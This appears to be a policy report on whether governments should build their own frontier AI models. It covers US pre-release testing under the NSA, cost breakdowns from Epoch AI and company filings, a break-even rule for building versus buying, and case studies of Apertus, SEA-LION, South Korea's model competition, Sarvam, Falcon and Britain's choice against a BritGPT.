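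The United States had much of this at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June the president gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day previews, also calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and rules out compulsory licensing. The previews apply to "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director designates.

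Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for a preview. The shorter period suits developers but gives testers little time to examine a complicated system. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the designation is compulsory: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to assign it.

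The NSA has the expertise and secure facilities to assess AI models, but it is an awkward choice for the job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Developers do not pay these centres, which avoids the conflict of interest in Microsoft's arrangement with Kratos.

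The NSA is also a customer. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out Mythos, partly to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China and other adversaries. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool may judge its public release too harshly, to keep the tool to itself, or too leniently, to stay on good terms with the supplier. The NSA also depends on its suppliers for the models it tests, and parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. The programme leaves out open-weight models, although nobody can withdraw them after release.

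Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the NSA restrains AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It also reports that the administration asked laboratories to pause mathematical research that might help to break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes such accounts, but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for the pause. If VandeHei is right, the government has something close to the licensing system that the president's order ruled out, and neither Congress nor the courts can easily review unannounced decisions.

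Foreign buyers also lose information. Shortly after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let publication continue as far as possible, and mentioned CAISI's public work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. Any government could read those findings for free. A small state without its own testers can't see the results of a classified benchmark, so it has to take the vendor's word, pay a private assessor or share a testing team with its neighbours. A state can test models without a domestic frontier laboratory, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done with leading American models before their release, but the Institute had the developers' consent, which a smaller country may find harder to obtain.

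## What it costs to build a frontier model and keep it current

The price usually quoted for a frontier model, hundreds of millions of dollars, covers only the final training run. A government that budgeted only for that run would run out of money long before it began, because a laboratory first has to work out what to train and how. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

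Two smaller Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose what they spent on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. These estimates are rough, and one video model makes up much of MiniMax's share. Still, all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they released.

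### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024, DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, which seemed to contradict these figures. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

The figure is believable for what it covers, but DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. If V3's training run made up the same share of research computing as the final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the development of R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model whose answers were used to train V3, and it assumes the chips were rented. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. A state buying that many would pay about $61 million if they cost $30,000 each, not including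 a building to house them.

A less experienced team would also pay more for the same run. Denain and Wu work out the cost of a run as

cost = (operations needed ÷ operations a chip really performs per hour) × price per chip-hour.

If chips in pre-training reach between 15 and 35 per cent of their theoretical speed, and an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00, a team at the bad end of both ranges pays almost five times as much for the same computation as a team at the good end. DeepSeek's engineers were unusually good at keeping their chips busy, and those at a new national laboratory probably wouldn't be.

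### The rest of the bill

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three laboratories. Its figures for the Chinese laboratories come from listing documents. It pieced together Anthropic's figures from press reports, so it calls them somewhat speculative.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
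| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Combined with Denain and Wu's figures, these put the final training runs at roughly a tenth of MiniMax's total spending and 7 per cent of Z.ai's. A government that is quoted a price for a training run should therefore multiply it by at least ten to estimate the cost of the whole programme. A state could avoid some of the "other" costs, such as advertising, but not the cost of serving the model, because officials will use a good model and the state will need chips to run it.

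The leading laboratories have since spent far more. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts obtained by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). The same accounts show that $19.2 billion went to research and development, of which OpenAI paid $10.6 billion to Microsoft (杨, *OpenAI财务数据*, 2026). Anthropic's operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Computing accounted for nearly $10 billion of that (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*).

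### Chips, buildings and power

Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States at $38 billion, with another $0.9 billion a year to run it. These costs come to about $8.5 billion a year when Epoch AI spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment and adds the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the computers need replacing after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

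Servers make up about 60 per cent of the total cost, so cheap energy would give a government little cost advantage. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use, a one-gigawatt site uses around $0.6 billion of electricity a year, and getting it free would cut the yearly cost by only about 7 per cent.

A state doesn't need a gigawatt to train a good model. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate put the cost of a 100-megawatt site with older servers at about $1.1 billion a year, which is somewhat more per megawatt. A country that can't buy American chips would have a harder time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

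Renting avoids the up-front cost, but short rentals are expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which "costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, and on a charge for matching employees' donations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A state that trains one model every year or two needs a great many chips for a few months and far fewer afterwards, so it must either pay the short-term price or own chips that stand idle between runs. A laboratory with millions of customers can use its chips to serve them between runs.

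Anthropic also has to choose between building and renting. It rents much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it and could put their own needs first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is now moving towards dedicated data centres that partners run for it. Anthropic can justify this because it will use the capacity every day. But demand could fall short, and the company cannot cancel about 70 per cent, by value, of $630 billion in infrastructure deals, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A government that builds its own model takes on this risk, which would stay with the vendor if the government bought access by the token.

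### Engineers on a public pay scale

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, which allows them to pay a great deal to keep good researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and any such offers went to very few people, but senior researchers at leading laboratories ordinarily earn millions of dollars, including shares. The General Schedule, which sets pay for most white-collar US federal staff, has a maximum a little below $200,000.

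The pay gap is fairly small relative to the cost of the whole programme. If a national laboratory hired 300 such people at $2 million each, it would spend $600 million a year, compared with $60 million at the top of the federal pay scale. The extra $540 million is about a tenth of a $5 billion programme, and a weak team could easily waste more than that on badly run experiments.

The political problem is harder, because a minister would have to explain to parliament, and to nurses in a pay dispute, why a public engineer earns many times the prime minister's salary. A state-owned company or a research institute usually has more freedom over pay than a ministry, which is a good reason to put the work there. A laboratory slightly behind the frontier can also hire for much less than the American leaders do: Z.ai's total staff bill was $72 million for half a year. Some engineers will accept lower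 pay to stay in their own country or work on a public project, though some of them will leave once a company makes them an offer.

AI is beginning to change how many engineers a laboratory needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. This could help a small national team, which can buy similar agents. But the leading laboratories can use new models before they sell them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI may "imminently" speed up AI progress enough to meet the company's definition of dramatic acceleration. If that happens, a state could fall further behind even if it hires good engineers.

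### How fast a finished model loses its value

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Costs fall because chips improve, developers get the same performance from smaller models, and vendors compete on price.

Suppose a state finishes a model that does work for which a vendor would charge $100 million in the first year. If prices fall 13-fold a year and the amount of work stays the same, the vendor would charge $7.7 million in the second year and $0.6 million in the third. Over three years the model saves the state $108 million before running costs, 92 per cent of it in the first year. If the programme finishes a year late, the state loses most of this saving.

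The true rate depends on the task. Estimates cited by *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year, for one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold. At 3.2-fold a year, the state would still get 71 per cent of its model's three-year savings in the first year.

A model kept for emergencies goes out of date more slowly than these prices imply. If it could process benefit claims in January, it can still do so in December, however cheap the alternatives have become. A model for cyber defence goes out of date much faster because it has to keep up with attackers whose tools keep improving.

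The newest AI capabilities are getting more expensive, even as older ones get cheaper. The most expensive single training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Total computing budgets have risen faster, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a state matched a laboratory's budget this year and then kept its own flat while the laboratory's tripled annually, it would be spending a ninth as much as the laboratory in two years. The state's models would still get better as its chips improved, but the laboratory's would improve much faster.

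Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative to building one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A state that spends billions and finishes a year behind the leaders may therefore end up with a worse model than one it could have downloaded for free.

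### Why a vendor can charge so little

If F is the fixed cost of developing a model, N the number of equally large customers and c the cost of serving each one, the average cost per customer is

F/N + c.

A state that builds a model only for itself bears the whole cost. By contrast, an agency that spent $10 million with Anthropic in 2025 provided about 0.2 per cent of the company's revenue. Its proportional share of the $4.1 billion research computing bill was about $9 million.

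Growth has increased this advantage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to nearly 60 cents in the third quarter, when the company was renting expensive short-term capacity.

Investors also subsidized customers. Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue in 2025, and OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, so both were selling below their full costs. A government can't count on that subsidy lasting. But if Anthropic had more than doubled its prices to cover its spending and kept every customer, the agency's bill would have risen from $10 million to about $22 million, still trivial compared with the cost of building a model.

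Selling access to others would raise N, but a good model doesn't guarantee many paying customers. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### A break-even rule

The main thing a foreign buyer gets for the extra money is insurance against a cut-off. Let K be the extra yearly cost of building over buying, and L the yearly loss from making agencies use a weaker model. Let g be the chance in any year that the state loses access to its foreign vendors, and D the damage that would follow. Building pays when

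K + L < g × D.

In terms of the earlier rule, ΔC + ΔG < 0, the left side is mostly production cost and the right side is one part of the contracting problem, the cut-off.

Suppose a state runs a programme for $5 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and saves $0.5 billion in fees to vendors. K is then $4.5 billion. If the state's model is as good as the one it replaces, L is zero. With a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, the damage would have to exceed

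4.5 ÷ 0.10 = $45 billion.

Every input here is an assumption, and the first understates the cost of building, because $5 billion is no longer enough for a frontier model. The result also assumes that the state has no other fallback and that its own model would prevent all the damage. Multiplying D by s removes these two assumptions, where s is the share of the damage that the state's model would prevent but a cheaper fallback would not.

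| Change to the example | Damage needed to justify building ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Extra cost is 0.6 a year | 6 |
| Extra cost is 20 a year | 200 |
| Weaker model costs agencies 1 a year | 55 |
| Chance of a cut-off is 2 per cent | 225 |
| Chance of a cut-off is 30 per cent | 15 |
| Own model prevents only half the damage | 90 |
| Fallback costing 0.2 a year already prevents 80 per cent | 215 |

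The last row matters most for policy. A fallback at that price, perhaps an open-weight model on the state's own machines, pays for itself once the damage from a cut-off exceeds $2.5 billion. The state's own frontier model would cost another $4.3 billion a year to prevent the 20 per cent of the damage that the fallback would not, and few plausible cut-offs would be bad enough to justify that.

Whether a cut-off could do $45 billion of damage depends heavily on how long it lasts. Fable was unavailable for 18 days in June 2026. To do that much damage in the same time, a cut-off would have to cost $2.5 billion a day, which is close to Switzerland's entire daily output. If the cut-off lasted a year, the same damage would be less than 5 per cent of Swiss annual output, or about 1 per cent of Japan's. A country that ran its hospitals, banks and government offices on foreign AI could conceivably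 lose that much.

A training programme costs about the same in Switzerland as in Japan, but losing access to a vendor's models does more damage in Japan because Japan is larger. Japan therefore has a better case for building its own model than Switzerland, and a group of European states would have a better case than any one of them.

Nobody can estimate g well, because no government has yet cut a friendly state off from every American vendor at once. A cautious government may want to pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their houses. If it would pay twice the expected loss, the threshold in the example falls from $45 billion to $22.5 billion.

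The United States has almost no reason to fear this kind of cut-off, since its own government would be the one ordering it. It can afford a $4.5 billion programme more easily than anyone else, but would have to justify the programme by its value for oversight or secret work.

### South Korea's steel mill

The British government's Foundation Model Taskforce decided that a British model was a poor use of public money. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the taskforce, sets out to make the strongest case for building one anyway.

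Its main example is steel. The World Bank judged in 1969 that steel was not an industry where South Korea had a comparative advantage. The country lacked iron ore, capital and skilled workers, and neighboring Japan had the most efficient producer in the world. The US Export-Import Bank declined to lend to POSCO, the planned steel company, but South Korea built it anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel", and four years later its costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel. A government that looked only at costs in 1969 would have missed this possibility, because POSCO lowered its costs through experience.

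Economists call this the infant-industry argument and usually apply two tests, which go back to John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. The industry must eventually survive without help, and its later gains must repay the help with interest. If a state spent an extra $4.5 billion a year for ten years, the total with 5 per cent interest would reach about $57 billion. After covering its own costs, the programme would then have to bring in at least $2.8 billion a year for ever. POSCO passed such tests, but it is a single example chosen because it succeeded. Other countries have spent public money on steel mills that never became competitive.

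Catching up in AI is also harder than it was in steel. A steel mill works for decades and its product does not become obsolete in a year, so POSCO had time to catch up, and the leading steelmakers were also improving slowly. Japan, then the leader, helped too. Its steelmakers supplied technology, and the country supplied much of the early finance. American AI laboratories, by contrast, are now trying to stop others from learning from them. Anthropic, for instance, has tightened its checks on research organisations and start-ups to prevent rivals from training on Claude's answers.

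Followers in AI can skip many of the experiments that the leaders had to pay for, because they already know what works. Denain and Wu tested this by checking whether followers devoted a larger share of their spending to final training runs. MiniMax did but Z.ai did not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Still, Z.ai spent about $312 million in the first half of 2025, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget, and by late 2026 its model was within seven months of the frontier in cyber work. Its spending has probably grown since, and it may have trained its model on American models' answers, but the example suggests that a capable follower can cost well under $1 billion a year to run.

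This brings the damage needed to justify building down to around $6 billion in the table, but only if nobody else offers a comparable model for free, and Z.ai currently does. The essay's best argument is that this may not continue. Developers spend billions on their models and have good commercial reasons to stop giving them away. Alibaba's Qwen series was once a mainstay of open models, but its two newest models are closed. Governments may also be unwilling to use Chinese models for defence, since nobody can yet reliably rule out hidden behaviour planted in the weights. A state worried about both problems has a reason to keep a modest team that can train a model, even if it mostly adapts other people's.

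The essay also predicts that a national model would improve a state's bargaining position. It would, but the size of the gain depends on how much the state spends on vendors. If the state used its alternative to negotiate a 20 per cent discount on $500 million of annual fees, it would save $100 million a year, which is useful but far less than $4.5 billion. It would get much of the same discount with an open-weight fallback. A national model might also make Washington less inclined to threaten a cut-off, because the threat would be less effective. That could be worth more than the discount, though nobody has measured it.

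### The case against, from Australia

Writing just after the United States lifted its June controls, Shen (2026) argues in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI* that training a frontier model will soon cost over a billion dollars. She says France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions without matching the American or Chinese leaders. She also argues that a weaker model is a poor substitute in national security, where the best model matters most. She therefore thinks Australia should try to influence how the United States shares its models with allies.

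Her cost figure covers only a training run, so the full programme would be even less affordable than she suggests. But the essay on steel proposes a fallback and advises against competing at the frontier, so other countries' failure to reach the frontier doesn't refute it. Influence in Washington is no substitute for a fallback either, since Britain lobbied for an exemption in June and did not get one.

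An earlier essay from USSC, a research centre in Sydney that studies the United States, adds longer-term objections. Governments may have to keep supporting their AI companies for years, "just as they do for private firms producing steel". The two sides draw opposite lessons from the steel industry. If many states build models at once, they may produce far more capacity than anyone needs. Other techniques could also overtake today's models, leaving Australia with an expensive investment in the wrong technology. The essay's figures stop in 2024, but the price of a given capability has fallen rapidly since then, which supports its warning that models will become a commodity.

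Shen's strongest evidence is that Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model for cyber defence. But a national model as good as the best open ones would have been six or seven months behind the frontier. Even if Australia had built one, it would have done better to keep using the American models it already had while it waited. Its own model would have been useful only if it had lost access to those models too.

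## What governments have built so far

The countries that Shen lists as having spent billions without matching the leaders had different aims, although Shen treats their programmes as attempts at the same thing. Switzerland and Singapore wanted open models that handle their own languages well. South Korea aimed for 95 per cent of the leaders' performance. The United Arab Emirates came fairly close to the frontier in 2023 and then turned to smaller models. Announcements and budgets don't show these differences, so the table lists what each programme bought.

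A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. The index is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Programme | Computing | Parameters | Distance from the frontier | Main use | Still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland: Apertus | 6 million GPU-hours for the main run | 70 billion | About two years at launch, on one estimate | Translation, research | Chips |
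| Singapore: SEA-LION | 76,000 GPU-hours for the 70B version | 70 billion | Depends on the base model | Southeast Asian languages | Base models, chips |
| South Korea: national competition | About 1,000 chips per team | 688 billion (SK Telecom) | Index 31 to 47 in August 2026, tenth place at best | Web portal, telecoms | Chips |
| India: Sarvam 105B | 4,096 chips | 106 billion | Index 18 in April 2026 | Indian languages | Chips |
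| UAE: Falcon | Up to 4,096 chips | 180 billion in 2023, 34 billion in 2025 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 | Arabic, research | Chips, and a US cloud in 2023 |

### Apertus and its GPU-hours

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, released Apertus in September 2025 together with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes a training set of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. The developers published their code and data recipes along with the weights. They also removed a website's pages from older collections if the site had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025.

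Published figures for the computing range from 6 million to more than 10 million GPU-hours because they cover different things. The lower figure is for the main training run. It fits the speed that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured, 723 tokens per second on each chip:

15 trillion ÷ 723 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5.8 million hours.

They call 6 million an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and a slow start. They estimate that a repeat with everything working would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million hours with overheads. EPFL's release statement, *Apertus*, gives the higher figure for the language model and research on other models together. According to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, the Swiss AI Initiative had planned from the start to use ten million hours across all its work. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) overstates the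 computing time used to train Apertus by attributing the whole amount to it.

At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, the main run would have cost about $12 million and the full ten million hours $20 million. The initiative also received 20 million francs from the body that funds the federal universities (EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*). Switzerland spent far less than a frontier laboratory does, so a weaker model was to be expected.

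A shortage of chips explains less of the gap than one might think. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token. DeepSeek's V3, which came out nine months before Apertus, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, so its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Apertus, the Swiss model, took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek's V3, yet Apertus was the weaker model. DeepSeek had a more efficient design and more experience, and it used another of its models to help train V3. The Swiss team had also excluded much useful data on principle. Doubling the number of Swiss chips would not have changed any of these factors.

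Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works extensively with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). This is one practitioner's judgement, but the developers' own benchmarks also show the 70-billion-parameter model well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, from July 2026, added image capabilities and improved reasoning, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

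People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knows of at least 70 deployments. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. A newsroom in Basel runs Apertus locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026).

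Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its tool for answering residents' questions. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and more readily admitted when it lacked information, but it still lagged in keeping to its sources, which matters most to Liip. The public version of the tool runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in that OpenAI family (Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*), which Liip found better for this job even though it wanted to like the Swiss model.

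### Singapore changes its base model

Singapore's government announced S$70 million for its national language-model programme in December 2023. Little of that can have been spent on the final training runs of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asia. Lu and colleagues describe two versions. The smaller one, with 9 billion parameters, took 1,350 GPU-hours to adapt from Google's Gemma. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $2,700, and the 70-billion-parameter version about $150,000.

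Finding text and building tests were the harder tasks. Nobody had good evaluation sets for Lao or Khmer, so the team created a benchmark called SEA-HELM. The team can run it on every later base model, including a vendor's, so it should stay useful longer than any version of SEA-LION.

A state that adapts an existing model still depends on whoever makes that model. Singapore's SEA-LION has moved from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen (Ho, 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*). Singapore could switch because both companies had released their models' weights, but Alibaba's newest models are closed, so it may have to look elsewhere for its next base model.

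One alternative is Switzerland's Apertus. AI Singapore, the body behind SEA-LION, has also built a version of its model on it. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what went into it. He added that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance. Switzerland's 6 million hours of computing therefore also benefited Singapore at no charge, which is good for the world but makes the spending harder for the Swiss government to justify at home.

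### South Korea's competition

South Korea is the clearest case of a middle power trying to nearly match the leading AI models. In June 2025 its government launched a contest to find the best homegrown model, with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. Five teams started, and in January 2026 the science ministry cut two of them, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It ruled that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. Motif Technologies, a start-up, took one of the vacant places.

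The ministry cut Motif in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Yet Motif's model had scored 47 on the index, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif objected to its elimination and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

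The scoring rules show how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' assessments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth

16 × 25/100 = 4 points.

The gap between the best and worst team was 2.4 points in the expert scores and 5 in the user scores, so a team could win the benchmarks by four points and still lose overall. The ministry said Motif did worse on usability. It had also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model specifically for the tests, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

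The programme's stated target was performance, and Upstage, the strongest team left, scored 37. That was less than 79 per cent of the best score, since several models worldwide scored above Motif's 47. Rewarding usability is still reasonable in a programme meant to get AI into factories and offices. SK Telecom can offer a model to millions of customers, and Upstage has tied its model to the web portal Daum.

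A shortage of computing power was part of the problem. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from around 768. The ministry values six months' use at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. If a B200 does roughly twice the work of one of the chips used to train Apertus, each team has enough for about one and a half training runs the size of Apertus's, with nothing left over for experiments. SK Telecom still trained a model with 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). LG argued that it had to make its model much larger, even though its scores rose more slowly as a result.

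Motif had the same public support as its rivals in the second round, a small research staff and the best benchmark score. As with DeepSeek and Apertus, the team seems to have mattered at least as much as the chips. A state that picks its teams in advance may miss the best one. Holding a competition helped identify Motif, although the organizers then eliminated it.

By autumn the government doubted its own design for the project. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and his ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final round. The ministry said the world had changed, particularly since Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese models had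 also been advancing when the project began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy. He has a point, because a target set as a percentage of the leading models' performance was bound to rise as those models improved.

In October the government kept the competition and added a second programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment from 2027. The government would take shares in the venture, perhaps through a special company, and private partners would have to match its investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion is for training data. That is about $290,000 a chip, so the sum presumably also covers buildings, networks and running costs. The government now hopes to compete with the leading Chinese open models, a lower aim than the word "frontier" in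 the project's name suggests.

The two programmes may interfere with each other. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in the old competition in February, and each can then join the new project or adapt its model for industry. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts anyone will use the national model once a better Korean one exists. Bae replies that most industrial jobs need a cheap, fast and secure model more than a huge one. This is true, but companies can already download cheap, fast models from abroad.

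### India and the Emirates

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. The mission mostly rents chips to start-ups, universities and public bodies at subsidised prices. Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, received access to 4,096 Nvidia chips and used public computing to train two models from scratch. The larger model scored 18 on the index and the smaller scored 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

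Those scores are low, and well below the Korean scores from four months later, but Sarvam's previous model, adapted from one by Mistral, scored 8. Training from scratch usually lowers quality at first, because the developer gives up everything the foreign base model had learned. Sarvam's newer model still beat its previous one, though part of the improvement must come from the newer model being more than four times as large.

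The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It was then the largest openly available model, and testers placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was only six months old. No other public programme in the table has come as close to the frontier of its day. The institute owned the model's weights, but it trained the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon and could not have done so without an American cloud company.

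The Falcon models that followed were much smaller. Small models cost much less to run, and Falcon 180B had been too large for most users' machines. Falcon 3 had 10 billion parameters. Falcon-H1, released in 2025, had 34 billion but was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, five times as many as Falcon 180B. The institute also made an Arabic version. Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, released a reasoning model in 2025. Even with the Emirates' money, its researchers chose to build on the weights of Qwen, another developer's model.

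### Why Britain did not build BritGPT

In early 2023, British newspapers and politicians began calling for a "BritGPT". The government promised £900 million for public computing that March and soon afterwards set up the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. According to the essay on comparative advantage and steel, the taskforce decided that a British model would be a poor use of public money.

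Figures from the time support that decision. A government review had just recommended that Britain buy 3,000 top-grade AI chips for its researchers, while OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000. A British model would have arrived late and been weaker than those ministries could already buy for a few pence a request. The taskforce spent its money on testing other developers' models and became what is now the AI Security Institute.

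In hindsight, Britain chose well. The institute has given the government early access to leading American models and staff who understand them, which a second-rate British model would not have done. Britain still had no model of its own to run when Washington cut off Fable in June 2026, but an open-weight fallback would have filled that gap, and the decision against BritGPT did not rule one out.

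### What the public machines can train

States have put more money into computers than into models. Three of the largest European machines use the same kind of Nvidia chip as the one that trained Apertus, so the Swiss run gives a rough measure of what each could do. In 90 days, with every chip on one job, a machine could perform about

6.7 × 10²⁴ × (number of chips ÷ 4,096) operations.

| Machine | Chips | Operations in 90 days (× 10²⁴) |
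|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 9 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 18 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 40 |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | At least 165 |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 × 10²⁴ operations and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 500 × 10²⁴. By those estimates, JUPITER could comfortably train a model like GPT-4 but would need about three years to train one like Grok 4. All three existing machines could train a model like DeepSeek V3.

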